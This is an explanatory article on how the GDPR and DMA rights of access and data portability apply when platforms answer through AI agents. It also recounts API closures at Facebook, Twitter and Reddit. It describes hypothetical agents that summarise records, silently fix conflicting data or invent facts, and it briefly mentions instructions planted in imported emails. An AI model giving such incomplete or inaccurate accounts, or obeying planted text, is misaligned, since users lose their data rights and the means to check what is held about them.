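Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as insufficient. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, as quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must put the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests (*Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, MLex, 2025).

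The words "actually applied" create a difficulty for platform agents. If a customer asks why they can no longer pay by instalments, a language model can write a convincing explanation without any access to the system that made the decision. The explanation might be right, but it would still be a guess. To comply, the agent would have to retrieve the factors that the system used. The duty mainly concerns decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. It does not normally cover the order of posts in a feed.

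### Self-service tools and layered answers

The EDPB accepts that platforms can answer access requests through self-service tools, such as a social network's "Download your personal data" button. A platform's agent could be such a tool under the same conditions. It must not limit what the person receives, and the platform must provide anything the agent can't deliver by other means. The platform must also still answer people who prefer to send a letter or an email. Users must be able to download their data, so an agent that only displays records on screen gives access to them but does not supply a copy.

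For large amounts of data, the EDPB also allows a *layered approach*, in which the platform presents the most relevant data first and the rest separately. Its example is a video streaming service with two buttons, one for recent viewing, account and payment information and one for technical logs and older history. Layering is acceptable only if the person would struggle to understand all the data at once. The platform must describe all the layers at the start and let the person choose them all immediately, without making a new request. The first layer should include whatever affects the person most, such as the customer segment the platform has assigned them to.

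In June 2023, Sweden's data protection authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor (about €5 million) for explaining too little about how it used customers' data. The authority accepted Spotify's division of the data into layers, because customers could find out what each layer contained and how to get it. Spotify said it would appeal.

### Two paragraphs about 12,000 records

Suppose a shopping platform holds 12,000 records about a user, and the user asks its agent for a copy of all their personal data. The agent replies in two paragraphs that the user joined in 2018, has placed 340 orders, mostly for books and kitchen goods, usually browses in the evening, and sees advertising based on those interests. It then offers to answer any questions.

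The answer is free, prompt and easy to read, but it is not a copy of the person's data. It summarises 340 orders as a total and thousands of page views as a habit, and it omits who receives the data and how long it is stored. The EDPB's short guide *Right of access* (EDPB, 2025) says people should receive "the actual data, not just summaries". The platform still has up to a month to send the rest, so it has not yet broken the law, but it will if it treats these two paragraphs as its final answer.

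There is a serious case for answering through conversation. The GDPR requires an answer to be intelligible as well as complete, and most people may understand very little from a file of 12,000 rows. The EDPB warns that hundreds of pages of log files could meet the right of access formally but not in practice. An agent can explain a code, find the one order that matters or read an answer aloud to someone who can't see the screen. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, made a related argument in *Balancing rights and obligations for an effective GDPR access right* (DIGITALEUROPE, 2022), that people who make a request do not necessarily want every type of data and that assuming they do would work against them.

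The EDPB's final guidelines nevertheless kept the assumption that a request covers everything unless the person clearly says otherwise. That seems right, because follow-up questions are a poor substitute for a copy. If each reply showed 20 records, the user would need 600 replies to see them all. The user would also have to know what to ask, and few would think to ask whether the platform had labelled them "likely to return goods" and used that label to withhold free delivery. Even a user who asked whether any labels existed could get a false "no" if the agent had no permission to read the database that held them.

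The platform might argue that its offer to answer questions was a request for clarification, which the GDPR allows when a company holds a lot of data about someone. Under the EDPB guidelines, a company that asks for clarification must also give an overview of all the processing that could concern the person, including any they might not expect, and "Ask me anything" doesn't do that. If the user replies that they want everything, the platform has to provide everything.

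The platform could comply by having the agent deliver the ordinary export and the information that Article 15 requires, with the same two paragraphs as an introduction. The user could then ask the agent questions about the file and check the answers against it. Someone who only wants to know what they bought in May can ask for that, and a full list of May's purchases would be a complete answer.

### When the agent gets facts wrong

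A false statement in an agent's answer can come from the platform's records or from the model, and the remedy depends on which. Suppose an agent tells a user born in 1957 that they were born in 1975. If the platform's database has 1975, the agent reported the record accurately, and the user can demand a correction under Article 16. If the database has 1957, the record is correct, but the answer is not an accurate copy of it. If the platform holds no date of birth, the model invented one. Only the record shows which of these happened, so a user who spots an error should ask for it.

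An agent can also do harm by correcting mistakes without telling the user. The EDPB says that a company must disclose the data as it holds them, including data that are inaccurate or that it should have deleted. Otherwise people could not find out where a mistake came from or who else received it. An agent that sees two conflicting addresses and reports only the more plausible one hides the conflict from the user.

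Complaints about inaccurate chatbots have mostly concerned general models that answer from what they learned in training. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because the chatbot's statements about people were not always accurate. OpenAI restored the service the next month after making changes that included a way to request the deletion of inaccurate information, but said it could not yet correct such errors. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator in April 2024 about a wrong date of birth, and to Norway's in March 2025 about a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted child murderer. An EDPB task force concluded in May 2024 that warning users about unreliable answers is useful but does not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle.

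Complying should be easier for platform agents than it was for OpenAI. OpenAI had no single entry to correct, because a model's information about a person is spread across billions of numbers. A shop stores a customer's date of birth in a database field, which its agent can quote. The general unreliability of language models is therefore a much weaker excuse for a platform that chose to have a model rewrite records it could have copied.

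### What to do after a poor answer

The first step is to save the agent's answer and send a written request to the platform's privacy contact. It can be as short as this:

> Under Article 15 GDPR, please send me a downloadable copy of all personal data you hold about me, including inferences, advertising categories, and your AI agent's memories and conversation logs. Please also include the information listed in Article 15(1) and (2).

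Users don't have to give a reason for requesting their data. Logging in should normally be enough to prove their identity, and the EDPB considers it disproportionate to demand a copy of an identity card from someone who has already logged in. If the request arrives on 5 March, the platform has until the end of 5 April to respond.

If the reply is incomplete, a specific follow-up works better than a general complaint. The platform's privacy notice lists the categories of data it collects, so the user can name those missing from the reply and ask whether the platform holds them and, if so, which exception it relies on to withhold them. According to the EDPB, repeating a request because the first answer was incomplete counts as a reminder, not a new request, so the platform can't charge for it as a second copy.

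The next step is a complaint to a data protection authority, which costs nothing. The user can choose the authority where they live, where they work or where the breach took place, and should attach the request, the reply and the agent's original answer. The authority can order the platform to comply and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the platform has its main European office in another country, the authority there usually leads the case. From April 2027, new EU rules will set deadlines for these cross-border investigations, generally 12 to 15 months.

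The user can also sue the platform, whether or not they have complained to the authority first. A court can order the platform to hand over the data and can award compensation, but only for damage that the user proves. According to *A request for access to one's own personal data* (CJEU, 2026), that damage can include losing control over one's data or not knowing whether a company has processed it. A user can also take the authority to court if it rejects the complaint or gives no update on it for three months. The man who asked CRIF for his data did so after the Austrian authority rejected his complaint in September 2019. The CJEU ruled in May 2023, more than four years after his request, and the case then went back to the Austrian court.

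Organisations handle access requests better than such cases suggest, though unevenly. In a joint exercise in 2024, 32 European data protection authorities examined how 1,185 organisations dealt with them. Two thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high, but they also found that some organisations had no documented procedure or interpreted the exceptions too broadly. Using official figures for 2018 to 2023, noyb calculated that only about 1.3% of cases before EU authorities ended in a fine. Many of the rest may have ended with the company supplying the data, but such a low risk of a fine gives a platform little financial reason to pay for a proper export.

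### Requests that a platform may refuse

Under Article 12(5), a platform may refuse a request or charge for it if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but the platform has to prove that it is. Repetition is the usual reason. According to the EDPB, how often users can ask before their requests become excessive depends partly on how quickly the data change. Users therefore have a reason to ask more often when an agent saves new memories every day than when a bookshop stores only their address.

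In March 2026 the CJEU decided that even a first request can be excessive. Case C-526/24 began when a man subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run German optician, and requested his data 13 days later. The company refused, citing reports that he regularly signed up for newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000. The court held that a company may refuse if it proves that the person made the request to create grounds for a compensation claim, rather than to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. A public record of many similar requests and claims can support that conclusion. Commentary on datenschutz notizen describes the threshold as difficult to meet. An ordinary customer's request to find out what an agent left out would not meet it.

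The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital law published on 19 November 2025, would let companies reject or charge for access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". According to a commentary on Mondaq, the company would still have to show that the request was manifestly unfounded or excessive, but a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) would require it to show abuse only to a "reasonable level". The recital would also treat overly broad and undifferentiated requests as excessive. A platform could try to use that against anyone who asks its agent for "everything", although people often ask for everything because they don't know what the platform holds.

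The business case for a change is that some people use access requests as leverage. Searching every system and blacking out other people's names takes time, and a small firm may find it cheaper to pay off someone like Brillen Rottler's subscriber. DIGITALEUROPE had already called in 2022 for a better balance between the two sides' rights and obligations.

Privacy groups think the amendment goes far beyond such cases. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objects that companies could refuse, delay or charge for a request by claiming that it was abusive or excessive, or that the person already had the information. A platform might make that last claim about anything its agent had mentioned in a chat. According to *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework* (Agence Europe), noyb called the package "the biggest attack on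 privacy rights in years". According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an official opinion on the proposal supported a clearer definition of abuse but recommended that it depend on abusive intention.

That test is better because the *Brillen Rottler* judgment already lets companies refuse requests from people who manufacture claims. The Commission's wording could also cover the dentist's patient, who wanted his records for a lawsuit rather than to protect his data, or a user collecting evidence for a dispute with a platform.

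The proposal has already changed in the Council, where member state governments negotiate. In *The Digital Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026), published on 17 March, EDRi welcomed a first compromise that removed several of the changes it considered most dangerous, but it still wanted the whole package rejected. The Council's presidency circulated a revised text, *Digital Omnibus* (Council of the EU, 2026), on 21 May for a meeting on 27 May. The Council and the European Parliament must both approve a final version before it can become law. Until then, platforms must apply Article 12(5) as it stands.

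## Moving data to another service

A copy of someone's data satisfies the right of access if it is complete and the person can understand it. Moving to another service also requires that the new service's software can load the data. Article 20 of the GDPR normally gives the user a file to transfer. Article 6(9) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to keep a connection open so that new data can be transferred too.

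### A file or a running connection

Under Article 20, a platform must supply the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and let the user pass it to another company "without hindrance". The user can also ask the platform to send the data directly, but only "where technically feasible", and companies do not have to make their systems compatible with each other. Most people who use the right therefore download a file from one service and try to upload it to another.

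A downloaded file starts to go out of date immediately. Someone who downloads five years of listening history from a music service on 1 March and switches on 1 April loses March's records unless they make another request. With continuous access, the old service would keep sending new records for as long as the user wanted. Bendinelli (2025), in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?*, points out that people could try a competitor while both services stayed up to date, and judge the two on quality rather than on how much data each held about them.

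| | GDPR Article 20 | DMA Article 6(9) |
|---|---|---|
| What the user normally gets | A downloadable file | A download, plus an API that other services can use |
| How current the data are | A snapshot | Updated continuously |
| Direct transfer to another service | Only where technically feasible | Required if the user authorises it |

Google's Data Portability API is a working example of the second column. According to the European Commission's guide for businesses, a company with a user's permission can use the API to collect that person's Google Search history free of charge, for up to 180 days per authorisation. In the United Kingdom, the Coalition for Online Data Empowerment, which represents more than 15 data businesses, called the API "currently voluntary" in its response to the proposed Data Portability conduct requirement and backed a rule to protect it. Amazon charges for its portability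 tool outside the EU. The software is much the same in each place, so the terms seem to depend mostly on legal requirements.

### What the draft joint guidelines would require

The fullest account of Article 6(9) is in draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR interact, which the EDPB and European Commission released for consultation in October 2025. Whether inferences are covered is disputed. In line with the gatekeepers' position, the draft excludes "derived or inferred data" from both Article 6(9) and the business users' right in Article 6(10). Individuals would then have to rely on the right of access to obtain that data.

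The draft would give users broad rights in nearly every other respect. They could port their saved playlists, the platform's record of what they clicked, their IP addresses and device settings, and even data that never leave their phone. They could choose particular kinds of data and a time range, and ask for past and future records in one request. The connection could last as long as they have an account. Gatekeepers would also have to keep an internal list of every category of data that users can port, which an investigator could compare with an agent's answers.

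Existing tools would need to change to meet these terms. Google's 180-day limit is hard to reconcile with a connection that can run indefinitely. Google and Meta have added recurring transfers, but the European Commission's April 2026 staff document describes schedules that run daily at most. Under the draft, data should be updated "as soon as possible" after the user creates them. Daily delivery is probably enough for moving photos, but not for an assistant that needs data on a flight cancelled an hour ago.

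The draft guidelines drew more than 100 responses. In March 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation* (2026) that it expected to adopt the final text in the last quarter of the year. *EU Tech Rules Pit Privacy Against Competition* (Bologa, 2026) still called the text a draft on 28 October, and there was no sign of a final version in early December. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, have a similar title but concern a different law. Even a final text would not bind the courts, but it would carry weight because only the Commission can impose fines under the DMA.

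### How an API transfer works

Take the shopping platform with 12,000 records about one user, and assume now that it is a gatekeeper. The user wants to move to a new shop, which has already registered with the platform as a recipient of data. Details vary between APIs, but a transfer usually follows these steps:

1. The user authorises the transfer. The new shop sends the user to the platform's own sign-in page, so it never sees the password. The platform then shows a screen naming the new shop and the data it wants.
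2. The user sets the scope, which is the list of things the new shop may read. Here the user allows orders and searches but refuses payment details.
3. The platform issues an *access token*, a long string of characters that the new shop attaches to each request as proof of permission. It works only within the agreed scope and usually expires quickly, although the new shop may be able to renew it without troubling the user. The user can cancel it at any time.
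4. The new shop requests the records in pages. At 500 records per page, it needs 24 requests. Each reply contains a marker for the start of the next page, and the last one has no marker, so the software knows when it has finished. If request 17 fails, it repeats request 17.
5. The new shop converts the format. The platform might store the time of a purchase as 1740787200, the number of seconds since the start of 1970, where the new shop expects "1 March 2025".
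6. The new shop imports the records and counts them. It might load 11,940 and reject 60 for products it does not recognise, and it can list those 60 for the user.

For continuous access, the new service keeps its permission and regularly requests data added since the last marker. Some platforms prepare an archive for the new service to collect instead of sending the data in pages, with much the same result.

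An API transfer can still be incomplete. If the platform never connected its returns database to the API, the new shop will receive every page of results but no returns data. The platform's documentation should show which categories of data the API covers.

Format conversion used to be the step that took the most work. If ten services each wrote a converter for every other service, that would take 90 converters (10 × 9). With a shared format, each service needs one converter for sending and one for receiving, or 20 in total. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit backed by Apple, Google and Meta, promotes this design. Its *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) extends the idea to AI services.

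Language models may make a shared format less necessary. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, had 15 people give an AI agent their data exports from several platforms. In one test, the agent was given a list of products a person later bought, mixed with 40 they did not buy, and had to pick out the purchases. With Amazon data alone, its top five picks included at least one of the purchases in 86.6% of cases, and adding Google data raised this to 90%.

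That is a modest gain from a small group, and the data were de-identified before the agent saw them, so the result is weaker evidence about raw files. A transfer also depends on reading every record, which picking likely purchases does not. An agent that rewrites 12,000 records into a new format could lose some. It would be safer to have the agent write a conversion program and then check that the output has as many rows as the input.

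### The same transfer by conversation

Now suppose the platform replaces the API with its agent. The agent lists 50 records per reply and accepts 20 messages a day from each user (both limits are invented). The user, or the new shop's software typing on the user's behalf, has to keep asking for the next batch:

12,000 records ÷ 50 per reply = 240 replies

240 replies ÷ 20 per day = 12 days

If the user creates 25 new records a day, another 300 will have accumulated by then, and sending them will take six more replies. After that, someone has to ask every day, because the agent sends nothing unless prompted.

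Most of the delay comes from the daily limit. Without it, 240 replies at 30 seconds each would take two hours, which many people would put up with once. Reliability is harder to fix. An API's marker specifies where each page ends, but an agent that has to interpret "the next 50" may repeat some records and skip others. If it repeated 100 records and skipped 100 others, the total would still be 12,000, so checking the count would not reveal the error.

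Copying records through a model also adds errors. If the model reproduced each record correctly 99.9% of the time, about 12 of the 12,000 would be wrong, and the chance of a perfect transfer would be 0.999¹²⁰⁰⁰, or about six in a million. An ordinary program that copies database fields does not make this kind of mistake. The new shop would also have to turn the replies back into records, and a change in the agent's phrasing could suddenly break the software that does this.

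As with an export, the agent could avoid these problems by starting the API transfer itself after the user has checked the scope on a normal authorisation screen.

### Would steering users to an agent breach the DMA?

Article 13(4) of the DMA bars gatekeepers from doing anything that undermines effective compliance with their duties, whether through contracts, technology or interface design. Article 13(6) also bars them from making users' rights "unduly difficult" to exercise, for example by presenting choices in a non-neutral way, and from giving worse service to people who use those rights. Neither paragraph requires proof that the gatekeeper meant to obstruct anyone.

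How this applies to a platform agent depends on what happens to the other routes:

| What the gatekeeper does | Does it meet Article 6(9)? | Does it breach Article 13? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an agent and leaves the API and download as they were | Yes, if they met it before | No |
| Has the agent start an API transfer on request | Yes | No |
| Keeps the API, but its agent answers transfer requests with a summary and never mentions it | On paper | Probably |
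| Lets users reach the transfer tool only after a long conversation with the agent | Doubtful | Probably |
| Closes the API and download and leaves only the conversation | No | Yes, but Article 6(9) is enough |

In the last case, the 12-day conversation doesn't meet the requirements of Article 6(9), so a complainant wouldn't need to rely on Article 13. The access is neither continuous nor real-time, and the new service can't use the data immediately.

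Article 13 matters most in the third case. Most people who ask about their data probably want an answer rather than a transfer, as a gatekeeper would point out. But someone who types "move my orders to another shop" has asked for a transfer, and an agent that replies "I can help you explore your orders here!" has steered them away from it, even if the gatekeeper's API works and anyone can find it on the help pages. The EDPB and European Commission say in their draft that portability options must be neutral and must not nudge users. They apply this to the interface where the user first makes the request, which includes the agent if users make requests to it.

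The gatekeeper could also argue that its agent is a separate product which the Commission has not designated. That might keep the agent's own chat logs outside Article 6(9), but it would not exclude the orders, because they come from the designated marketplace and Article 13 covers any behaviour that undermines the gatekeeper's duties for that service.

No published decision has tested this argument on an AI agent. By April 2026 the Commission had found two companies, Apple and Meta, in breach of the DMA, and neither case was about portability. The Meta decision is still relevant because it depended on the choice Meta gave its users, which was to accept the combination of their data or pay for a subscription. A complaint about an agent would need similar evidence of what users saw. The most useful evidence would be saved conversations in which people plainly asked for a transfer, preferably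 from many accounts, since one bad reply might be a fluke.

For platforms that are not gatekeepers, the nearest equivalent is the phrase "without hindrance" in Article 20. In 2017 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, interpreted it as covering legal, technical and financial obstacles, including excessive delay or complexity in retrieving the full set of data. Having to send 240 messages seems both excessively slow and excessively complex. A chat transcript would also probably not count as structured and machine-readable, although a file that the agent produced in a standard format could.

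### How well the rights have worked

Early research on Article 20 of the GDPR found that users could often export their data but could seldom move it easily to another service. Wong and Henderson (2019), in *The right to data portability in practice*, sent 230 portability requests to a wide range of organisations. The files arrived in many formats, some of which did not meet the GDPR's requirements, and some organisations confused portability with other rights. Syrmoudis and colleagues (2021), in *Data Portability between Online Services*, examined 182 services, including the 100 most visited websites in Germany. They checked what data users could export from each service and what they could import.

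Syrmoudis and colleagues found that more popular services exported more data and offered more ways to import data than their smaller rivals. This was surprising because dominant companies should have the most to lose from letting users take their data elsewhere. They suggested that the large services lost few customers by offering generous exports because nobody had built the infrastructure for direct transfers. If so, a good export tool is weak evidence that people can switch services.

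The DMA was meant to supply the missing connections, but it began badly. Forty days after the compliance deadline, MyData Global, a non-profit that campaigns for people's control over their data, announced an open letter demanding enforcement (*Calling on the European Commission to Enforce Data Portability*, 2024). That November it published *Interoperability and the DMA in Action* (2024), a study of how easily developers could access the gatekeepers' APIs. *Can data portability shift power in Europe's digital ecosystem*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reports that developers faced cumbersome verification, security assessments that did not suit them, and gatekeepers that failed to communicate. At the time of the article, Meta did not yet offer automatic transfers.

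Data transfer has improved in some ways. According to the European Commission, by April 2026 Meta had merged two older tools into one API, opened a portal for developers and let users schedule transfers for up to three years. Google had let users choose the period their data covers. Apple and Google were testing a way to move messages, photos and passwords between iPhones and Android phones, which could matter to far more people than any API for developers.

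The Commission says the impact is "already tangible" and reports that thousands of users have downloaded data and around 40 outside companies have connected to the APIs. Those numbers are small compared with the 45 million monthly users that a single service normally has before it is designated. Such low use means that portability has not yet put much pressure on the gatekeepers, but it doesn't prove that the tools are bad, since most people may not want to move and many have never heard of the tools.

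Most of the companies that have connected do not replace the gatekeepers either. The Commission's examples include Fabric, which gathers a person's data from several platforms, turns them into a usable description of that person and shares selected parts with other apps and AI agents. Sharing of this kind may become the main use of Article 6(9). A user who would never leave Google might still want another company's assistant to have access to their search history.

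### Moving from one AI assistant to another

AI assistants ought to be among the easiest services to leave. Bendinelli notes that prompts, memories and projects are essentially text, and that most chatbots already export them in a structured file with the time of each message. Connections to outside services are fairly standard too, because many assistants reach email or calendars through MCP. A user could take a list of these connections to a new assistant, along with settings such as "may read email but not send it", but would normally have to authorise each connection again, since an access token belongs to the app that received it.

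The difficulty is importing data into the new service. When Bendinelli wrote in December 2025, none of the main chatbots accepted imports. By September 2026, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026), users could import memories into Anthropic's Claude as well as export them, and Google had published guidance on bringing chat data into Gemini. A request for portable memory on OpenAI's developer forum had made no progress. The Initiative calls progress "inconsistent and very incomplete", and cites a June article by Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, "Don't Let Perfect be the Enemy of Portable", for the view that companies could do more, especially to support imports.

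The law does little to help users import their data into a new service. Article 20 obliges the old service to release the data but not the new one to accept them. Article 6(9) doesn't apply to stand-alone assistants, since the Commission has not designated any. New services have a commercial reason to accept imports, because a customer who arrives with five years of history is more likely to stay. This is probably why some offer import tools without being required to.

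People can also move their data by hand, commonly by asking the old assistant to write out everything it remembers about them and pasting the text into the new one. As described above, the old assistant may summarise, leave things out or embellish, and the company that owns it has no particular reason to make the answer good. A user who wants to transfer more than a rough outline is better off also downloading the official export and comparing the two.

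Some people need to give a new assistant only a rough introduction to themselves. *I quit ChatGPT* (2026), a Tom's Guide writer's account of moving to Claude and Gemini, describes the difficulty of switching as "mostly psychological" and compares the process to forwarding mail. It also advises deleting ChatGPT memories before leaving, because cancelling a subscription may not erase them. This is one person's experience, and moving a chatbot's notes about someone's tastes is much simpler than moving an agent that does work for them.

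An agent's data are harder to locate. The Data Transfer Initiative describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the surrounding software that supplies its tools, memory, files and permissions. An AI travel agent might keep "prefers aisle seats" in its memory, a half-finished itinerary in a working folder, and a spending limit of €300 in its permission settings. An export of the chat history could leave out all three. The Initiative argues that the data are harder to separate when one company supplies both the model and the harness, but that this makes regulators' work easier because they can order that company to fix the problem.

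Several groups want a shared store of memory that different assistants could use, so that people would not have to move it each time they switch. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) proposes a common protocol for such a store. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) compares portable memory to open banking, in which customers let other companies use their account data under common security rules. The comparison is a little discouraging, because in Europe it took legislation to make the banks take part.

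### Security and other people's data

An ongoing connection is more dangerous than a one-time export because a dishonest app with lasting permission can collect future messages as well as past ones. The draft by the EDPB and European Commission includes several safeguards against this. The gatekeeper must check that the user gave permission, keep proof of it and encrypt the data in transit. For long-running transfers, the gatekeeper may send reminders at most once every three months, and the user can switch them off.

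The draft is stricter about what a gatekeeper may ask the company receiving the data. The gatekeeper may ask who the company is and whether the data will leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It may not ask what the data are for, whether the company complies with the GDPR or whether it has had security breaches. The reason given, that past problems do not necessarily predict future ones, is rather weak, since most people would want to know if an app had leaked its users' messages before.

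A better reason for the rule is that a gatekeeper that vets recipients is deciding which of its competitors may have its customers' data. The developers' complaints about unsuitable security assessments show the problems this can cause. Someone independent should do the vetting. The Data Transfer Initiative now runs a registry of recipients with an accreditation badge, which is a start, although some gatekeepers are among its backers. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, recommends security certification before outsiders get deep access to operating systems, and privacy safeguards before they get search data. Requiring similar certificates for portability would conflict with the draft, which says gatekeepers should not impose their own or any other security standards on what happens after the transfer.

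Other people's data raise a different problem, because the user cannot consent for them. A chat history includes friends' messages, and an uploaded address book includes contacts' phone numbers. Under the draft, Article 6(9) covers such data if they are part of what the user provided or generated. Gatekeepers would have to offer tools for excluding other people's data, and give anyone the gatekeeper has already identified a link to a dashboard showing who received their data. This is a reasonable compromise, but it mostly helps people who check the dashboard, and would do little for someone without an account whose number was in the address book.

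Bologa gives the example of a garage repairing a company's connected vehicles, which may need diagnostic records that also reveal where employees have been. The garage can't do the repair without some of this data, but giving it everything would be excessive. An API with narrow scopes can supply the fault codes without the locations, provided that the two are stored separately.

Chat histories need more care than shopping records because people tell assistants about illnesses, debts and marriages. In *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), the Data Transfer Initiative asks whether services will encourage users to transfer sensitive chats without safeguards, or even mislead them into doing so. Imported text can also contain planted instructions, such as an order in an old email to forward future messages. Bendinelli thinks imports are probably no riskier than what AI companies already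 deal with, which seems right as long as the new assistant treats the text as information rather than commands. Letting users review and delete memories before the import would reduce both risks.

None of this gives a platform much reason to offer an agent instead of an API. An agent that repeats a friend's messages discloses them just as an API does, and the user can then paste them anywhere. With an API, the user can at least exclude the messages beforehand, and the platform has a precise record of what it sent.

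## Preparing for an interface to be withdrawn

People can use an API to move data only while the platform keeps it running. Since 2012, platforms have closed or narrowed many APIs that no law required them to offer, often after thousands of developers depended on them. Those closures show how much warning people got and which kinds of access tended to last.

### Facebook and other people's data

Facebook opened its platform to outside apps in 2007. In the early years, someone who installed an app could give it their friends' data as well as their own. On 30 April 2014 Facebook introduced version 2.0 of its Graph API, the interface through which apps read profiles and connections, and gave existing apps a year to move to it. The new version removed permissions such as access to friends' photos. Cross (2015) wrote in *What to Expect on April 30* that the aim was to give people more control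 over what they shared with apps. CloudSponge (2015), which makes software for importing contacts, decided that Facebook was no longer worth supporting because the new version listed only friends who already used the same app.

The change came too late to protect data that apps had already collected. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook profiles gathered through a personality quiz. On 4 April, *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) put the number of people affected at up to 87 million and announced a long list of restrictions.

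This time most developers got no notice. Archibong (2018), in *API and Other Platform Product Changes*, told developers that apps using the Events and Groups APIs would lose access that day and would have to pass a new review to get it back. Silicon Republic's *A guide to the new privacy changes at Facebook* reports that Facebook also closed an old Instagram API immediately, instead of in July as planned. SlickRemix, which made a plugin that showed Facebook posts on other websites, apologised to its users in *Facebook API Changes on April 4th, 2018* (2018) for having to retire the group and event feeds without warning. Facebook removed data overnight even though it had promised in 2014, in *Version 2.1*, to keep each version of the API available for two years after releasing the next.

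The restrictions could also mislead developers. When an app requested a withdrawn field, such as someone's work history, the API returned an empty value rather than an error, so the developer could easily assume the person had never filled it in.

### Twitter closes, and X partly reopens

Twitter launched its API in September 2006, when the service was six months old. On 16 August 2012, Twitter (2012) announced limits on *clients*, the apps used in place of Twitter's own. A new client needed permission to serve more than 100,000 users, and a client already above that number could at most double its users. Developers had six months to adapt after the new version of the API was released. Twitter said it wanted a consistent experience and a better view of who was using the API. It also published a chart that encouraged analytics tools for businesses and discouraged consumer clients. When Tweetro,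 a client for Windows 8, asked for a higher user limit that November, Twitter replied that it discouraged apps that replicated its core product, according to *What happens when a Twitter client hits the token limit* (2012).

In January 2023, three months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter shut out the remaining clients. On 2 February it announced that all free API access would end a week later, without naming a price (Daring Fireball's *Twitter Is Turning Off All Free Access to Their APIs Next Week* (2023) has the text of the notice). The shutdown ended up taking about three months. Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) reported that the cheapest paid plan cost $100 a month for 10,000 posts, and enterprise plans cost $42,000 to $210,000. *Twitter’s $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* (Stokel-Walker, 2023)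 reported that academics had published more than 17,500 papers based on Twitter data since 2020. In a survey by a coalition of researchers, respondents listed over 250 projects that the change put at risk.

Musk blamed "bot scammers & opinion manipulators", in a post quoted by Social Media Today (2023). That reason fits the outcome badly, because the free tier Twitter offered after criticism let users write posts but not read them, which shut out researchers and still allowed bots to post.

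X, formerly Twitter, partly reversed course in February 2026. It dropped its $200 and $5,000 monthly plans for new customers and began charging $0.005 to $0.015 per call, according to heise online's *Usage-based instead of flat rate*. Heise online calculated that moderate use would soon cost as much as before. Commercial services still need an enterprise plan (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan*).

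X charges $0.001 per item for reading one's own posts, likes and bookmarks, so 12,000 records cost $12. The user has to own the developer app that makes the request, which most people will never set up. The interface also keeps changing. According to its changelog, X retired one function in March on five days' notice, although it had an equivalent ready, and removed following and liking from all self-serve plans in April.

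### Reddit, in two rounds

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge heavy users of its API. It said that supporting outside apps cost it "multi-millions of dollars" a year (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023), and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, objected to giving AI companies valuable training material for free. Developers learned the price in late May. Fortune (2023) reported that it was 24 cents per 1,000 calls and that Reddit said 98% of apps would stay free.

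The developer of Apollo, a popular Reddit client, calculated that at that price he would owe about $20 million a year for roughly seven billion calls a month. Huffman disputed the estimate. Apollo closed on 30 June, after eight years of free access, according to MacRumors' *Popular Reddit App Apollo Shutting Down on June 30* (2023). Platformer's *Reddit goes dark* describes the timing as the most pressing problem. The changes took effect within 30 days, but Apollo had sold annual subscriptions and owed some customers up to a year of service.

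The second round is larger. In late 2025 Reddit stopped letting developers create their own API keys and began approving every app itself. Postpone, a service for scheduling posts, told its customers they would have to publish each Reddit post by hand from a phone notification. In August 2026 Reddit announced that outside apps would have to move to its own developer platform, with a $1 million fund to help them (The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026)). At that point it still promised limited public access to the API.

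According to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, Reddit announced on 30 September, eight weeks after the promise, that it would stop taking new requests on 31 October, start removing unregistered apps on 12 January 2027 and close public access in March. RSS, a simple feed format that lets software follow new posts without logging in, would end on 13 November. Moderators got a replacement for RSS alerts, but ordinary readers did not. Partners with written agreements are exempt. In late October Reddit also said it was moving to a logged-in service, although its homepage would stay open to everyone (Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*).

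### CrowdTangle and Slack: a closure with a substitute

Journalists and researchers used CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Meta, to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would close the tool on 14 August, and it did. Meta said its newer Content Library gave a fuller picture. But only academics and non-profit researchers could apply for the library, so most commercial newsrooms lost their access in the year of a US presidential election.

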